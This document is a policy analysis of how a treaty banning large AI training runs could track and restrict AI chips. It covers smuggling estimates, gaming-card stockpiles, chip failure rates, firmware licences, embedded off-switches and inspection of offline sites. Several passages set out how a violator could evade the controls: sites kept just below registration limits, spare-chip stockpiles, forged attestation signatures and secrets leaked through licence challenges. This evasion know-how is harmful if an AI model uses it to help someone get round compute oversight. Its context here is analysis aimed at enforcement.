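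Chips do not always stay with the first buyer. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, November 2026) reported on a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies based in the United States. Some had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to other firms in Southeast Asia. After a few such sales, the manufacturer's customer list no longer shows who has the hardware.

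Chip smuggling into China is the best-studied example, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

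Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. For the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted. It reduced that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up, assuming that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all diversion. The resulting median was 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000.

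The detection rate is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI considered values from 10% to 80% and based its central figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The agreement between the two sides makes the estimates more credible, but some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both. The vendor calculation also relies heavily on earlier work at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

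| Estimate of smuggled compute, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The ChinaTalk total includes the think tank's figure for 2024. Epoch AI's numbers are higher mainly because it thinks smugglers have moved to newer chips, with Blackwell models making up about half of the 2025 traffic. The three estimates are otherwise close, and all have wide margins of error.

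Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, although other passages suggest most of the hardware went there.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, but acknowledges that none of them may have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced the $4.6 billion importer to a network of owners who may have ties to China.

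Prosecutors have brought further cases since then. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling servers worth over $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). At a typical server price of $35,000 per H100, $300 million would buy about 8,600 H100s, more than 500 times the number at which the draft treaty requires registration. By December 2025 the department had broken up an earlier network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Gomes.

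Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when nobody is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. If the missing $3 billion was all spent on Blackwell chips at about $40,000 each, it would have bought 75,000 of them, or 190,000 H100-equivalents. This is an upper estimate for this route because servers contain other expensive parts. C4ADS looked for individual shipments and documented only 50 between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It considers this count almost certainly too low because it included only chips that the documents named explicitly.

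Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced AI chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

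Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is still investigating. If Megaspeed turned out to be innocent, the total in Epoch AI's list of cases would fall by about 40%. The testimony does establish that Nvidia, which has the best sales records in the industry, accepts that some of its hardware has gone to places those records don't show, but it gives no new estimate of how much.

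Senators were also worried about chips that never enter China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its estimate, which is right for counting hardware, because an inspector can visit the data centres that hold them, even if finding out who rents them takes more work.

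A ban might still find smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, and a government that had joined an agreement could order their owners to declare them. The American exporter's ignorance would then matter little. But if Beijing wanted an undeclared reserve, chips that appear in no foreign sales record would be the obvious ones to keep. At 16 H100-equivalents per site, 660,000 would fill about 41,000 sites, each just below the registration limit.

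### A stockpile of gaming cards

US export controls largely exempt graphics cards made for gaming. The processors in these cards, like most AI chips, are called graphics processing units (GPUs). *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked whether Chinese buyers could get around the controls by accumulating gaming cards. News reports had already described Chinese workshops refitting the cards with more memory or data-centre casings, and resellers stockpiling them.

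IAPS simulated purchases up to 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and slowly enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. In the second, they invest massively and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible because the US government would react, and uses it only as an upper bound. In the third, enforcement is better, so the buyers can import fewer cards legally and must smuggle the rest. IAPS reviewed the technical literature and interviewed specialists in distributed computing to judge how well the cards would work together.

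They concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. When training large models, a data-centre chip would be about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035, because chipmakers improve data-centre products faster and have a commercial reason to keep cheap cards from competing with them. But a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and provides three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar.

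IAPS found the threat moderate for competition between states. The stockpile would have at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips. That would still be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the training compute IAPS expected for the then-unreleased GPT-5.

Much smaller collections would also matter under a ban. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in one year takes 80 H100s at 40% utilization, or 240 gaming cards at the study's ratio of three to one. Comparing ordinary peak rates instead gives a ratio of about twelve to one for an RTX 4090, or around 950 cards. Either number fits in a small warehouse, where fast local links avoid most of the losses that come from pooling machines over household connections. The registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to between 48 and 190 such cards, if the treaty counts gaming cards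 as AI chips at all.

IAPS expected demand for such stockpiles to depend on whether developers could instead get domestic chips, smuggled chips or rented computing abroad. Chinese developers can currently get all three, so they have less reason to use gaming cards. A ban that closed off these alternatives would give violators anywhere more reason to use gaming cards.

### One frontier run on phones and computers

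Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Astral Codex Ten reports the figure without the calculation. Alexander finds it reassuring because he can barely imagine even the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, and cannot imagine it doing so in secret.

Suppose that training the frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP and that the run lasts four and a half months, the longest that makes sense at today's pace of progress. By the compute formula, a data centre at 40% utilization would need about 21,000 H100s. If 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers can do the same work, all of them together have the computing power of 210,000 to 430,000 H100s.

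Their theoretical capacity, including the graphics cards inside the computers, is 6 to 21 million H100-equivalents, so Plan A's estimate implies that only 1 to 7% of it would go into useful training. That loss is severe but believable. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP suits a model of about 900 billion parameters. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold the working values for just over half a billion parameters, so the operator would have to split each copy of the model among about 1,600 phones. Phones also overheat, run down their batteries and go out of range. If anything, 5 to 10% looks optimistic for the violator.

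The estimate depends on what Plan A means by a frontier model. If the training run were ten times larger and used the same share of the world's devices, phones and computers would together be equivalent to 2 to 4 million H100s. That would still be a small fraction of the AI chips now in use.

Alexander's argument is weaker at the ban's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times lower than 10^26. With the same losses and length of run, reaching 10^24 FLOP would require 0.05 to 0.1% of the world's phones and computers, or about 3 to 6 million devices. If the violator could take two years, roughly a million would be enough. Software companies reach that many devices, so the number alone does not rule the project out. But each device would have to work hard for months while exchanging large amounts of data with the others, which would give its owner, the network operators and security researchers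 many chances to notice.

There is also little reason to try, because about 210 H100s could do the same run, and they cost around $7 million with their servers. A Chinese vendor told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, according to one of the reports Epoch AI collected. If those were H100s, one such black-market order could replace several million phones.

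An overseer with limited staff should therefore start with the AI chips held outside the largest companies, especially those that smugglers or resellers have moved out of the sales records. Plan A estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could do more frontier training than all the phones and computers in the world. Gaming cards deserve attention when someone gathers a few hundred in one place. Phones, consoles and ordinary PCs can stay off the register as long as the compute needed for a dangerous model remains anywhere near today's level.

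## Does the gap close by itself as old hardware wears out?

Every chip that cannot attest will eventually break. If all new chips can attest, the amount of hardware beyond the overseer's reach should shrink over time, and the overseer might only need to wait. Gomes makes a version of this argument, comparing the changeover to the end of leaded petrol and to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases governments set strict rules for new production and tolerated the old products for some years. Gomes accepts that old data-centre chips will keep running for a long time, but argues that the fraction of compute outside any governance will fall as new chips spread.

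If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up 15% of the total in two years and 6% in three. If none of them breaks, they could still do as much training as they can now. That capacity matters more than their share under a ban, because the ban's compute ceiling is fixed, whereas share matters to a company trying to keep up with its competitors. A ban would also slow the production of new chips, so the share would fall more slowly. If total compute grew by only 10% a year, today's chips would still make up three-quarters of it after three years.

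### From chip design to installed base

Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. According to one informal estimate, based on conversations with semiconductor companies, adding a security feature takes more than two years if it's built into the chip itself, a few months if it's an extra security processor on the circuit board, and one to two months if it's new firmware. A circuit that Nvidia agreed to add to its chips today would therefore reach buyers in 2029 at the earliest.

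The new circuit would then have to spread through the fleet, and a ban would slow this down by limiting chip production. The newsletter writer Chris Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, calculated the ages of chips in a fleet whose owners replace each one after about six years. If the fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are two years old or younger, compared with only 33% if it stops growing. Those are also the shares of chips that would have the new circuit two years after its launch.

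Delay widens the gap while sales are rising. At 2.6-fold annual growth, one year of sales adds 1.6 times the stock that existed at the start of the year.

### How often AI chips fail

The most quoted failure rate for AI chips is 9% a year, which SpaceDaily attributed to a Meta study of its Llama model. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives no such rate. It lists the reasons why the training of Llama 3.1 405B stopped during 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned. The other 419 had these causes:

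| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 91 |
| Other GPU problems | 29 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of host machines | 32 |
| Everything else | 30 |

The paper reports a GPU share of 58.7%, but its own counts give 64%. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems of all kinds account for about 78%.

Zeoli explains that the 9% comes from adding the 148 faulty GPUs to 72 errors in the chips' main memory, then scaling the total from 54 days to a year. But Meta was counting interruptions, and most memory errors go away once the chip has swapped the faulty row of memory for a spare and restarted. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Even if each of the 268 GPU problems had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been 11% a year, and more than half the chips would have survived five years.

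Records of replacements are more useful. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Delta's 848 A40 and A100 chips had 63,253 logged errors in about two and a half years. A single chip produced 99% of the most common type of error, and a reset or a reboot clears most of the serious ones. Only six of the 848 chips, or 0.7%, had memory errors too severe for automatic correction, mostly during initial testing. According to Zeoli, Delta's operators replaced six A100s and H100s. The H100 rate is based on two chips over five months, so the true figure could easily be several times higher.

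A longer record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs from Titan's older batch, including replacements, and counted 4,220 failures. Earlier research had linked the failures to faulty resistors on the circuit boards. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that reliability also depended on how well the GPUs shed heat, which varied with position because cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet. In the coolest third of the cabinets, survival after six years ranged from over 90% in the best positions to just over 60% in the worst.

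| Evidence | Observation | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | About 4 of 448 replaced in 2.5 years | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100s | About 2 of 608 replaced in 5 months | 0.8% |
| Titan, older batch | 22% failed in up to 7 years | About 4% |
| Titan, coolest third of cabinets | 60–90% alive after 6 years | 2–8% |
| Llama 3.1, if every GPU problem killed a chip | 268 of 16,384 in 54 days | 11% |
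| Forum claim, if half the chips fail in 5 years | No data | 13% |

One participant in an online forum discussion of Plan A wrote that, as they understood it, most GPUs break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a covert project that could not buy more. None of these fleets lost chips that fast. Sean Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces a stronger claim, that AI chips last three years at most, to an anonymous Google architect whom a research service had probably paid for an interview. Google has since said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit from making their hardware look durable, but Titan's record also points to lives well beyond three years.

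Chips might fail faster at a covert site than in these data centres, especially if the site had to improvise its cooling. There is little evidence about chips older than nine years, and their failure rate could rise steeply.

The closest comparison for gaming cards is cards that cryptocurrency miners ran around the clock for years. Goedecke remarks that old mining cards seem to work, but gives no failure rate. Second-hand buyers mostly see the cards that survived, so the remark shows that some cards can withstand years of heavy use, but not how many.

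### Chips that retire before they break

Company accounts suggest shorter lives. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their AI hardware over five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta extended its own to 5.5, according to filings collected by Hudson Labs. The investor Michael Burry thinks that two to three years would be more realistic and that current schedules could inflate reported earnings by over $176 billion in 2026–2028, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia defends an assumed life of four to six years.

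These numbers describe how long a chip is worth owning. In a filing quoted in Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025), Amazon attributed its change to the "increased pace of technology development". Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) notes that a chip can be economically obsolete while still running. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data centre's electricity is limited, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn several times as much. Epoch AI found that chip designs from Nvidia's V100 of 2017 onwards dropped out of the ten largest training runs a median of 3.9 years after release.

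A violator who cannot buy newer chips has no such reason to retire old ones. By Zeoli's figures, electricity for an A100 costs about five cents an hour, or some $440 a year. Commercial retirement could even make the problem worse, because retired chips can end up in the untracked stock unless their owner destroys them or records where they go. Google's cloud business switched off its last P100s nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's cloud business retired the V100 after eight, in both cases while the chips still worked.

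### Spares and repair

Operators of large clusters already plan for failures. The developers of the K2 language model kept four spare machines for the 60 in use, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a spare and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Titan's operators also repaired chips, in two rounds of work on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards.

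A violator could do the same on a smaller scale by storing spare chips. Suppose it wants to keep 80 H100s running at a covert site for ten years, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP every year at 40% utilization. It would need 32 spares if it lost 4% of its running chips a year and 120 if it lost 15%, assuming stored chips do not deteriorate. All 120 would fit in 15 eight-chip servers. Spares cannot increase the total stock of old chips, but they let a site run at full speed for years while that stock shrinks.

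### Wear against better algorithms

Meanwhile, algorithmic efficiency makes each surviving chip more useful. For a fixed group of old chips, the two effects combine as follows:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − loss rate) × efficiency growth

Capacity here means the ability to produce capable models. If 15% of the chips are lost each year and efficiency grows by 50% a year, capacity is multiplied by 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275 annually. It therefore rises by about 27% a year even though the number of chips falls. After ten years only a fifth of the chips would be left, but they could do 11 times as much as all of them could at the start.

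The break-even gain is loss rate / (1 − loss rate), which is about 18% for a loss of 15%. Below that, wear wins.

| Chips lost per year | Break-even efficiency gain | Yearly change at 1.5-fold (assumed under the treaty) | At 3-fold | At 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | × 1.5 | × 3.0 | × 5.9 |
| 4% | 4% | × 1.4 | × 2.9 | × 5.8 |
| 15% | 18% | × 1.3 | × 2.6 | × 5.1 |
| 33% | 50% | × 1.0 | × 2.0 | × 4.0 |

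The last two columns use estimates of today's efficiency gains, and at those rates wear hardly matters. Even under the treaty's assumed restrictions on research, capacity would grow unless owners lost a third of their chips every year, several times the loss in any of the fleets above. At Titan's loss rate of about 4% a year, capacity would shrink only if the restrictions nearly stopped algorithmic progress.

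Chips that authorities seize, buy back or register also count as losses to a violator. With 4% wear and a 50% efficiency gain, governments would have to remove about 31% of the remaining chips each year to keep capacity from growing. With threefold gains, they would have to remove 65%.

The model probably overstates the danger somewhat. Better methods may need number formats or amounts of memory that old chips lack. A site also loses memory whenever a chip breaks. If four of its 16 H100s have broken and it has no spares, the largest AI model it can train falls from 91 billion parameters to about 68 billion. But these effects would have to cancel most of the yearly efficiency gain before the old chips became less dangerous with age.

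### Attested chips that drop out

The model also doesn't account for chips that can attest today but will lose that ability while they still work. These chips will add to the ungoverned stock.

Some chips that can attest today will stop being able to when the manufacturer ends support. Attestation needs firmware updates to fix security flaws, and an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints. Once updates stop, the overseer must either accept firmware with known flaws or reject a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. According to Zeoli, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from CUDA, its main programming software, in August 2025, eight years after that generation launched. If Nvidia also ended attestation support after eight years, the first H100s would lose it around 2030, before a metering programme that started now would reach wide coverage.

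Even if only a small share of attested chips lose attestation each year, they can replace all the unattested chips that wear out. Suppose attested chips eventually outnumber unattested ones nine to one, and 4% of the unattested chips break each year. The unattested stock would not shrink if about 0.44% of the attested chips lost attestation each year. To prevent this, a mandate could require manufacturers to support chips for as long as they work, or require owners to hand them in when support ends. Under a stopping mandate, chips that no longer receive licences would shut down by themselves.

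A break in the signature scheme would be more sudden. Attestation relies on signatures being hard to forge without the secret key. If someone found a practical way to forge one, a false report would look the same as a true one, and altered firmware could pass as the manufacturer's own. Licence checks would fail too. In Petrie's off-switch design, thousands of small circuits on each chip check licences with a common signature algorithm called ECDSA. The public key is built into the circuit to prevent tampering, so no update can replace it. Having many circuits would not help, because all those that use the broken algorithm would accept the same kind of forgery.

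Petrie warns that an attacker might find the secret key by brute force, perhaps with a quantum computer. A state might also know of weaknesses in an algorithm and keep them secret. The overseer would then keep trusting reports that the state's agents could forge.

If someone learned to forge the signatures on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the existing method could no longer verify anything about those chips. The two generations made up 11 million of the 18 million H100-equivalents sold by late 2025. At 4% a year, wear removes about 0.7 million from a stock of 18 million. One such break would therefore add as much to the ungoverned stock as wear would remove in 15 years at that rate. Firmware updates might restore attestation on chips that already support a second algorithm, but they could not change a key or a check built into the silicon.

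Petrie recommends putting several kinds of security circuit on each chip, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with no public-key cryptography at all. One kind uses secret keys stored on the chip, which an attacker with physical access might extract. In another, the chip and the overseer hold the same long list of random bits, and each licence reveals some of them. With monthly licences, about half the list would be exposed after five years, so this protection could wear out before the chip does. Whichever circuits are chosen must be on the chip from the start, because nobody can add one after its sale.

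## Can a machine with no network connection be held to the rules?

A machine without a network connection cannot answer an overseer's challenge, but its chips can still enforce a rule by themselves. Gomes therefore argues that hardware governance can accommodate offline use. A chip would check its licence locally, slow down or stop when the licence expired, and resume once someone delivered a new one. This is broadly right for new chips, although the designs need years of further work. It does not help with chips bought before those designs existed.

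### Lawful offline users

Gomes lists military systems, industrial control and government installations where sovereignty is a concern. O'Gara and colleagues say many leading AI developers also want air-gapped systems for better cybersecurity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a facility that needs powerful GPUs to analyse dangerous data and cannot reveal the details of its work.

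A ban could not simply require all offline machines to connect. Governments would be unlikely to sign an agreement that exposed their weapons systems and classified laboratories to intruders. The requirement could also undermine the ban by making capable models easier to steal, since retraining a stolen model takes much less compute than training a new one. And an overseer could not remotely detect a machine whose owner ignored the requirement.

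### Permission that runs out

An overseer cannot switch off an offline chip by sending it a command, because the owner controls every message that reaches it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. If the owner blocks messages, the chip cannot receive a renewal and shuts down when its licence expires.

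The table compares this approach with two others that also work without a constant connection. The maturity ratings come from Ansari and date from April 2026.

| Design | What the chip must contain | When approval lapses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence checked by firmware | Signed firmware, a block on older versions, secure memory | The chip stops or slows to 1% of normal speed | Near-term on existing security hardware; needs research to resist a state |
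| Embedded off-switch, with approvals carried in by hand | Thousands of security blocks in the silicon | Each block stops its part of the chip | Needs research and development |
| Fixed set of partner chips | Secure identities and, probably, encrypted links | Nothing expires; the chip stops if it detects a change to the set | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on site equipment |
| Periodic inspection | Nothing, though seals and secure logs help | The overseer can treat a refused visit as a breach | Deployable now |

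*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the simplest kind of licence, a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file. At start-up, the chip checks for a licence with a valid signature, the right identity number and a higher serial number than any it has used. It then records the serial number and begins work. The allowance falls with every cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts until it finds another licence.

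Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles per second would use it up in a week and, at 40% utilization, perform around 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP in that time.

This arrangement suits an air-gapped site because very little information has to leave it. The owner sends the regulator a list of chip identities, by email if necessary, and loads the licences that come back. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also expect offline licensing to work at air-gapped sites, and suggest couriers could deliver licences on physical media. Because the H100 appears to have the necessary security features already, Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low.

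Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones. For an offline site, this means that either a signed report has to leave the building or an inspector has to come in.

Short licences would limit the damage, but the chip may not be able to record enough of them. The safest place to record used licences is a row of one-time fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence took one fuse, a hundred fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences, or about eight years with monthly ones.

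Even with short licences, a larger problem remains, because clock cycles measure how much a chip works but not what the work is for. Petrie chose them because the design only had to enable or disable chips. A laboratory with 1,000 licensed H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a month with every licence valid, and one with 100 would need about ten months. Licensing can therefore stop an offline owner whom the overseer no longer trusts, but the overseer needs some other way to decide whom to trust.

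How much a chip should shut down when its licence lapses is also a policy choice. If such chips kept 1% of their speed, 1,600 H100s would still compute as fast as 16 working ones, the draft treaty's registration limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips without a licence fall back on a basic set of permissions, such as working in small clusters or running models that authorities have approved as safe. A hospital or factory could then keep its systems running even if the overseer withheld licences for political reasons. But owners could refuse updates to these permissions, so any loophole might stay open for as long as the chips worked.

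### The embedded off-switch

A firmware licence depends on one check, and an attacker who defeats that check can use the whole chip. The embedded off-switch, which Petrie proposed in September 2025, avoids this by using thousands of security blocks that each make their own check. Each block sits beside an essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data.

1. When the power comes on, every block has an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot compute.
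2. Each block generates a fresh 128-bit random number as its challenge.
3. The chip collects the challenges and sends them out, usually through its owner, to whoever authorises its use.
4. The authoriser signs a licence for each challenge and returns it.
5. Each block checks its own licence and adds the permitted amount to its allowance. The allowance falls with every operation, and at zero the block halts the circuit it controls.

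Because a licence is valid only for a number that the block has just produced, the owner cannot reuse licences or stockpile them. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie designed the scheme mainly to resist a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and more than 10,000 chips to unlock. Resisting a state that holds the chips is a more ambitious goal.

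Petrie expects licences to last for days, so that a chip can keep working through a network failure, and mentions satellite links and hand-carried storage devices as emergency channels. At a permanently offline site, hand-carried storage would be the normal channel. A site that receives a visit once a month would need licences lasting at least a month. Each power cut would also reset every allowance to zero and leave the site idle until someone completed another exchange. A research laboratory might tolerate that, but it would be hard to accept in a weapons system or a power station.

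Petrie puts the outgoing challenges at about 10 kB and acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centres may also worry about leaks through them. That size is roughly the output of one chip, since the numbers from 1,000 blocks take up 16 kB. The numbers from 10,000 blocks would take up 160 kB.

A security officer cannot rule out hidden secrets by reading the data, because well-encrypted secrets look like random numbers. How much this matters depends on what the site is protecting. If a site has 1,000 chips and each sends 10 kB a day, the total is 10 MB a day. A model with 91 billion parameters takes up about 180 GB, so smuggling it out this way would take around 50 years. But a 32-byte encryption key or a short secret document would fit into a single chip's message. AI developers guarding their models could probably accept this risk, but intelligence agencies might not.

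One of Petrie's alternative designs could answer the objection. Each block makes its challenge from its own identity and a count of the licences it has used, rather than from a random number. An outsider can predict this challenge, so a guard could check every byte before it left the site. Each block would need permanent memory, about 2,000 write-once bits for five years of daily licences. Predictable challenges would also make stockpiling possible again, because the authoriser could sign licences far in advance.

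None of this is close to production. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that, according to recent assessments, most enforcement mechanisms are policy proposals without designs that chip engineers could build.

### A fixed set of partners

A different approach is to limit how many chips can work together. In the fixed-set design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip exchanges data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Encrypting all traffic between chips could enforce this, since a chip outside the group would lack the keys to read the traffic. A chip that detected an unauthorised change to the group would stop working.

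This would be convenient for offline users, who would need no renewals or couriers, but it would make repairs harder. At a loss rate of 4% a year, a set of 1,000 chips would lose about 40 in the first year, and O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

The bigger weakness is that separate fixed sets can still cooperate over slow links. Ansari cites a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to keep traffic outside the set below 1 gigabyte per second. That limit is 80 times the speed of the household connections over which Rahman found large distributed training runs feasible. Several fixed sets in one building could therefore train a model together, with some loss of efficiency. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for such training about 100-fold, and they doubt that fixed sets will remain useful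 for long.

Al Ramiah and colleagues still expect some versions to take less than a year, while Ansari calls the chip-level version speculative. They are partly describing different things. Authorities could soon require slower cables and physical separation between groups of chips, but would then have to inspect the site to check that nobody had changed the cables.

### Inspectors and the records they need

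Inspection works with any chip, including an old one, as long as the overseer knows where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates monitoring a data centre's perimeter as highly feasible within two years. Both sides would watch the fences, gates and cameras to make sure nobody added or removed chips, much as inspectors did under the START nuclear arms treaty.

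This would account for the hardware but not for how it is used. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one. An inspector who visits an offline site twice a year therefore needs records from the months in between.

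Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would issue a signed receipt for every job. The receipts, including those for idle time, would have to add up to the site's full capacity, so a hidden training run would leave a shortfall. The processors could combine the receipts into a single statement, for example that no run had exceeded a set number of FLOP. A classified laboratory could show a foreign inspector this statement without revealing its work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that the facility would have to stop data from leaving for processing elsewhere, which a well-run air-gapped site already tries to do.

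Receipts and licences would work best together. The inspector would hand over new licences only after checking that the receipts were in order, which would also expose any stockpile. But between quarterly visits, 1,000 H100s could still do three times the computation the ceiling allows, and the inspector would learn of it only afterwards. Large offline sites would need either very frequent visits or chips that block long training runs on their own. Petrie and colleagues think their design could block such runs, but warn that adequate physical security might take several years to develop.

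### Old chips and the limits of the claim

Every design that stops a chip needs hardware or firmware that today's offline machines lack. Owners cannot add security blocks to a finished chip. Firmware licensing could in principle reach an H100 already in use, but only if the owner installs the update and permanently blocks the older version. Petrie suggests compelling owners by law, or making the update a condition of warranties and future chip purchases. Those measures might work on a university or a cloud company, but they would do little to sway an owner who took a machine offline to evade the ban. Old offline machines therefore escape both reporting and stopping mandates, and new ones will too until chipmakers change their designs.

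Gomes's claim about offline use therefore applies only to later generations of chips, where it is convincing for ordinary lawful users. Governments are a harder case, because their military laboratories have the best reasons to work offline and are also where a government could most easily break the ban. Licences would restrain these laboratories only if the government did not have sole control of the signing keys, and receipts would do so only if foreign inspectors could examine the hardware. Whether hardware governance can accommodate these sites depends more on what states will let inspectors do than on how a chip checks its licence.

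Gomes's proposal is also less strict than a ban would need to be. It would restrict a chip that missed a compliance check without shutting it down immediately, and the initial rules would record large training runs without forbidding any. A ban would have to set the restricted speed low enough that even a large group of such chips could not finish a prohibited run.

### What isolation costs a violator

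Going offline also limits a violator. Distributed training over the internet needs a connection at every site, so an isolated site has to hold all the hardware for its own run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. The table uses that figure and 40% utilization.

| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in one year | Power |
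|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (ceiling for retraining an existing model) | 8 | 8 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP (ceiling for a new model) | 80 | 80 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 8 MW |

Isolation is a major obstacle for a run larger than GPT-5's but a minor one for a run that only just breaks the ban. A site that draws 8 megawatts gives off heat that is hard to disguise and is close to the size that satellites reliably detect. A site with 80 H100s would fit in a shipping container. Better algorithms will weaken this constraint further, because they reduce the number of chips a violator has to gather in one place.

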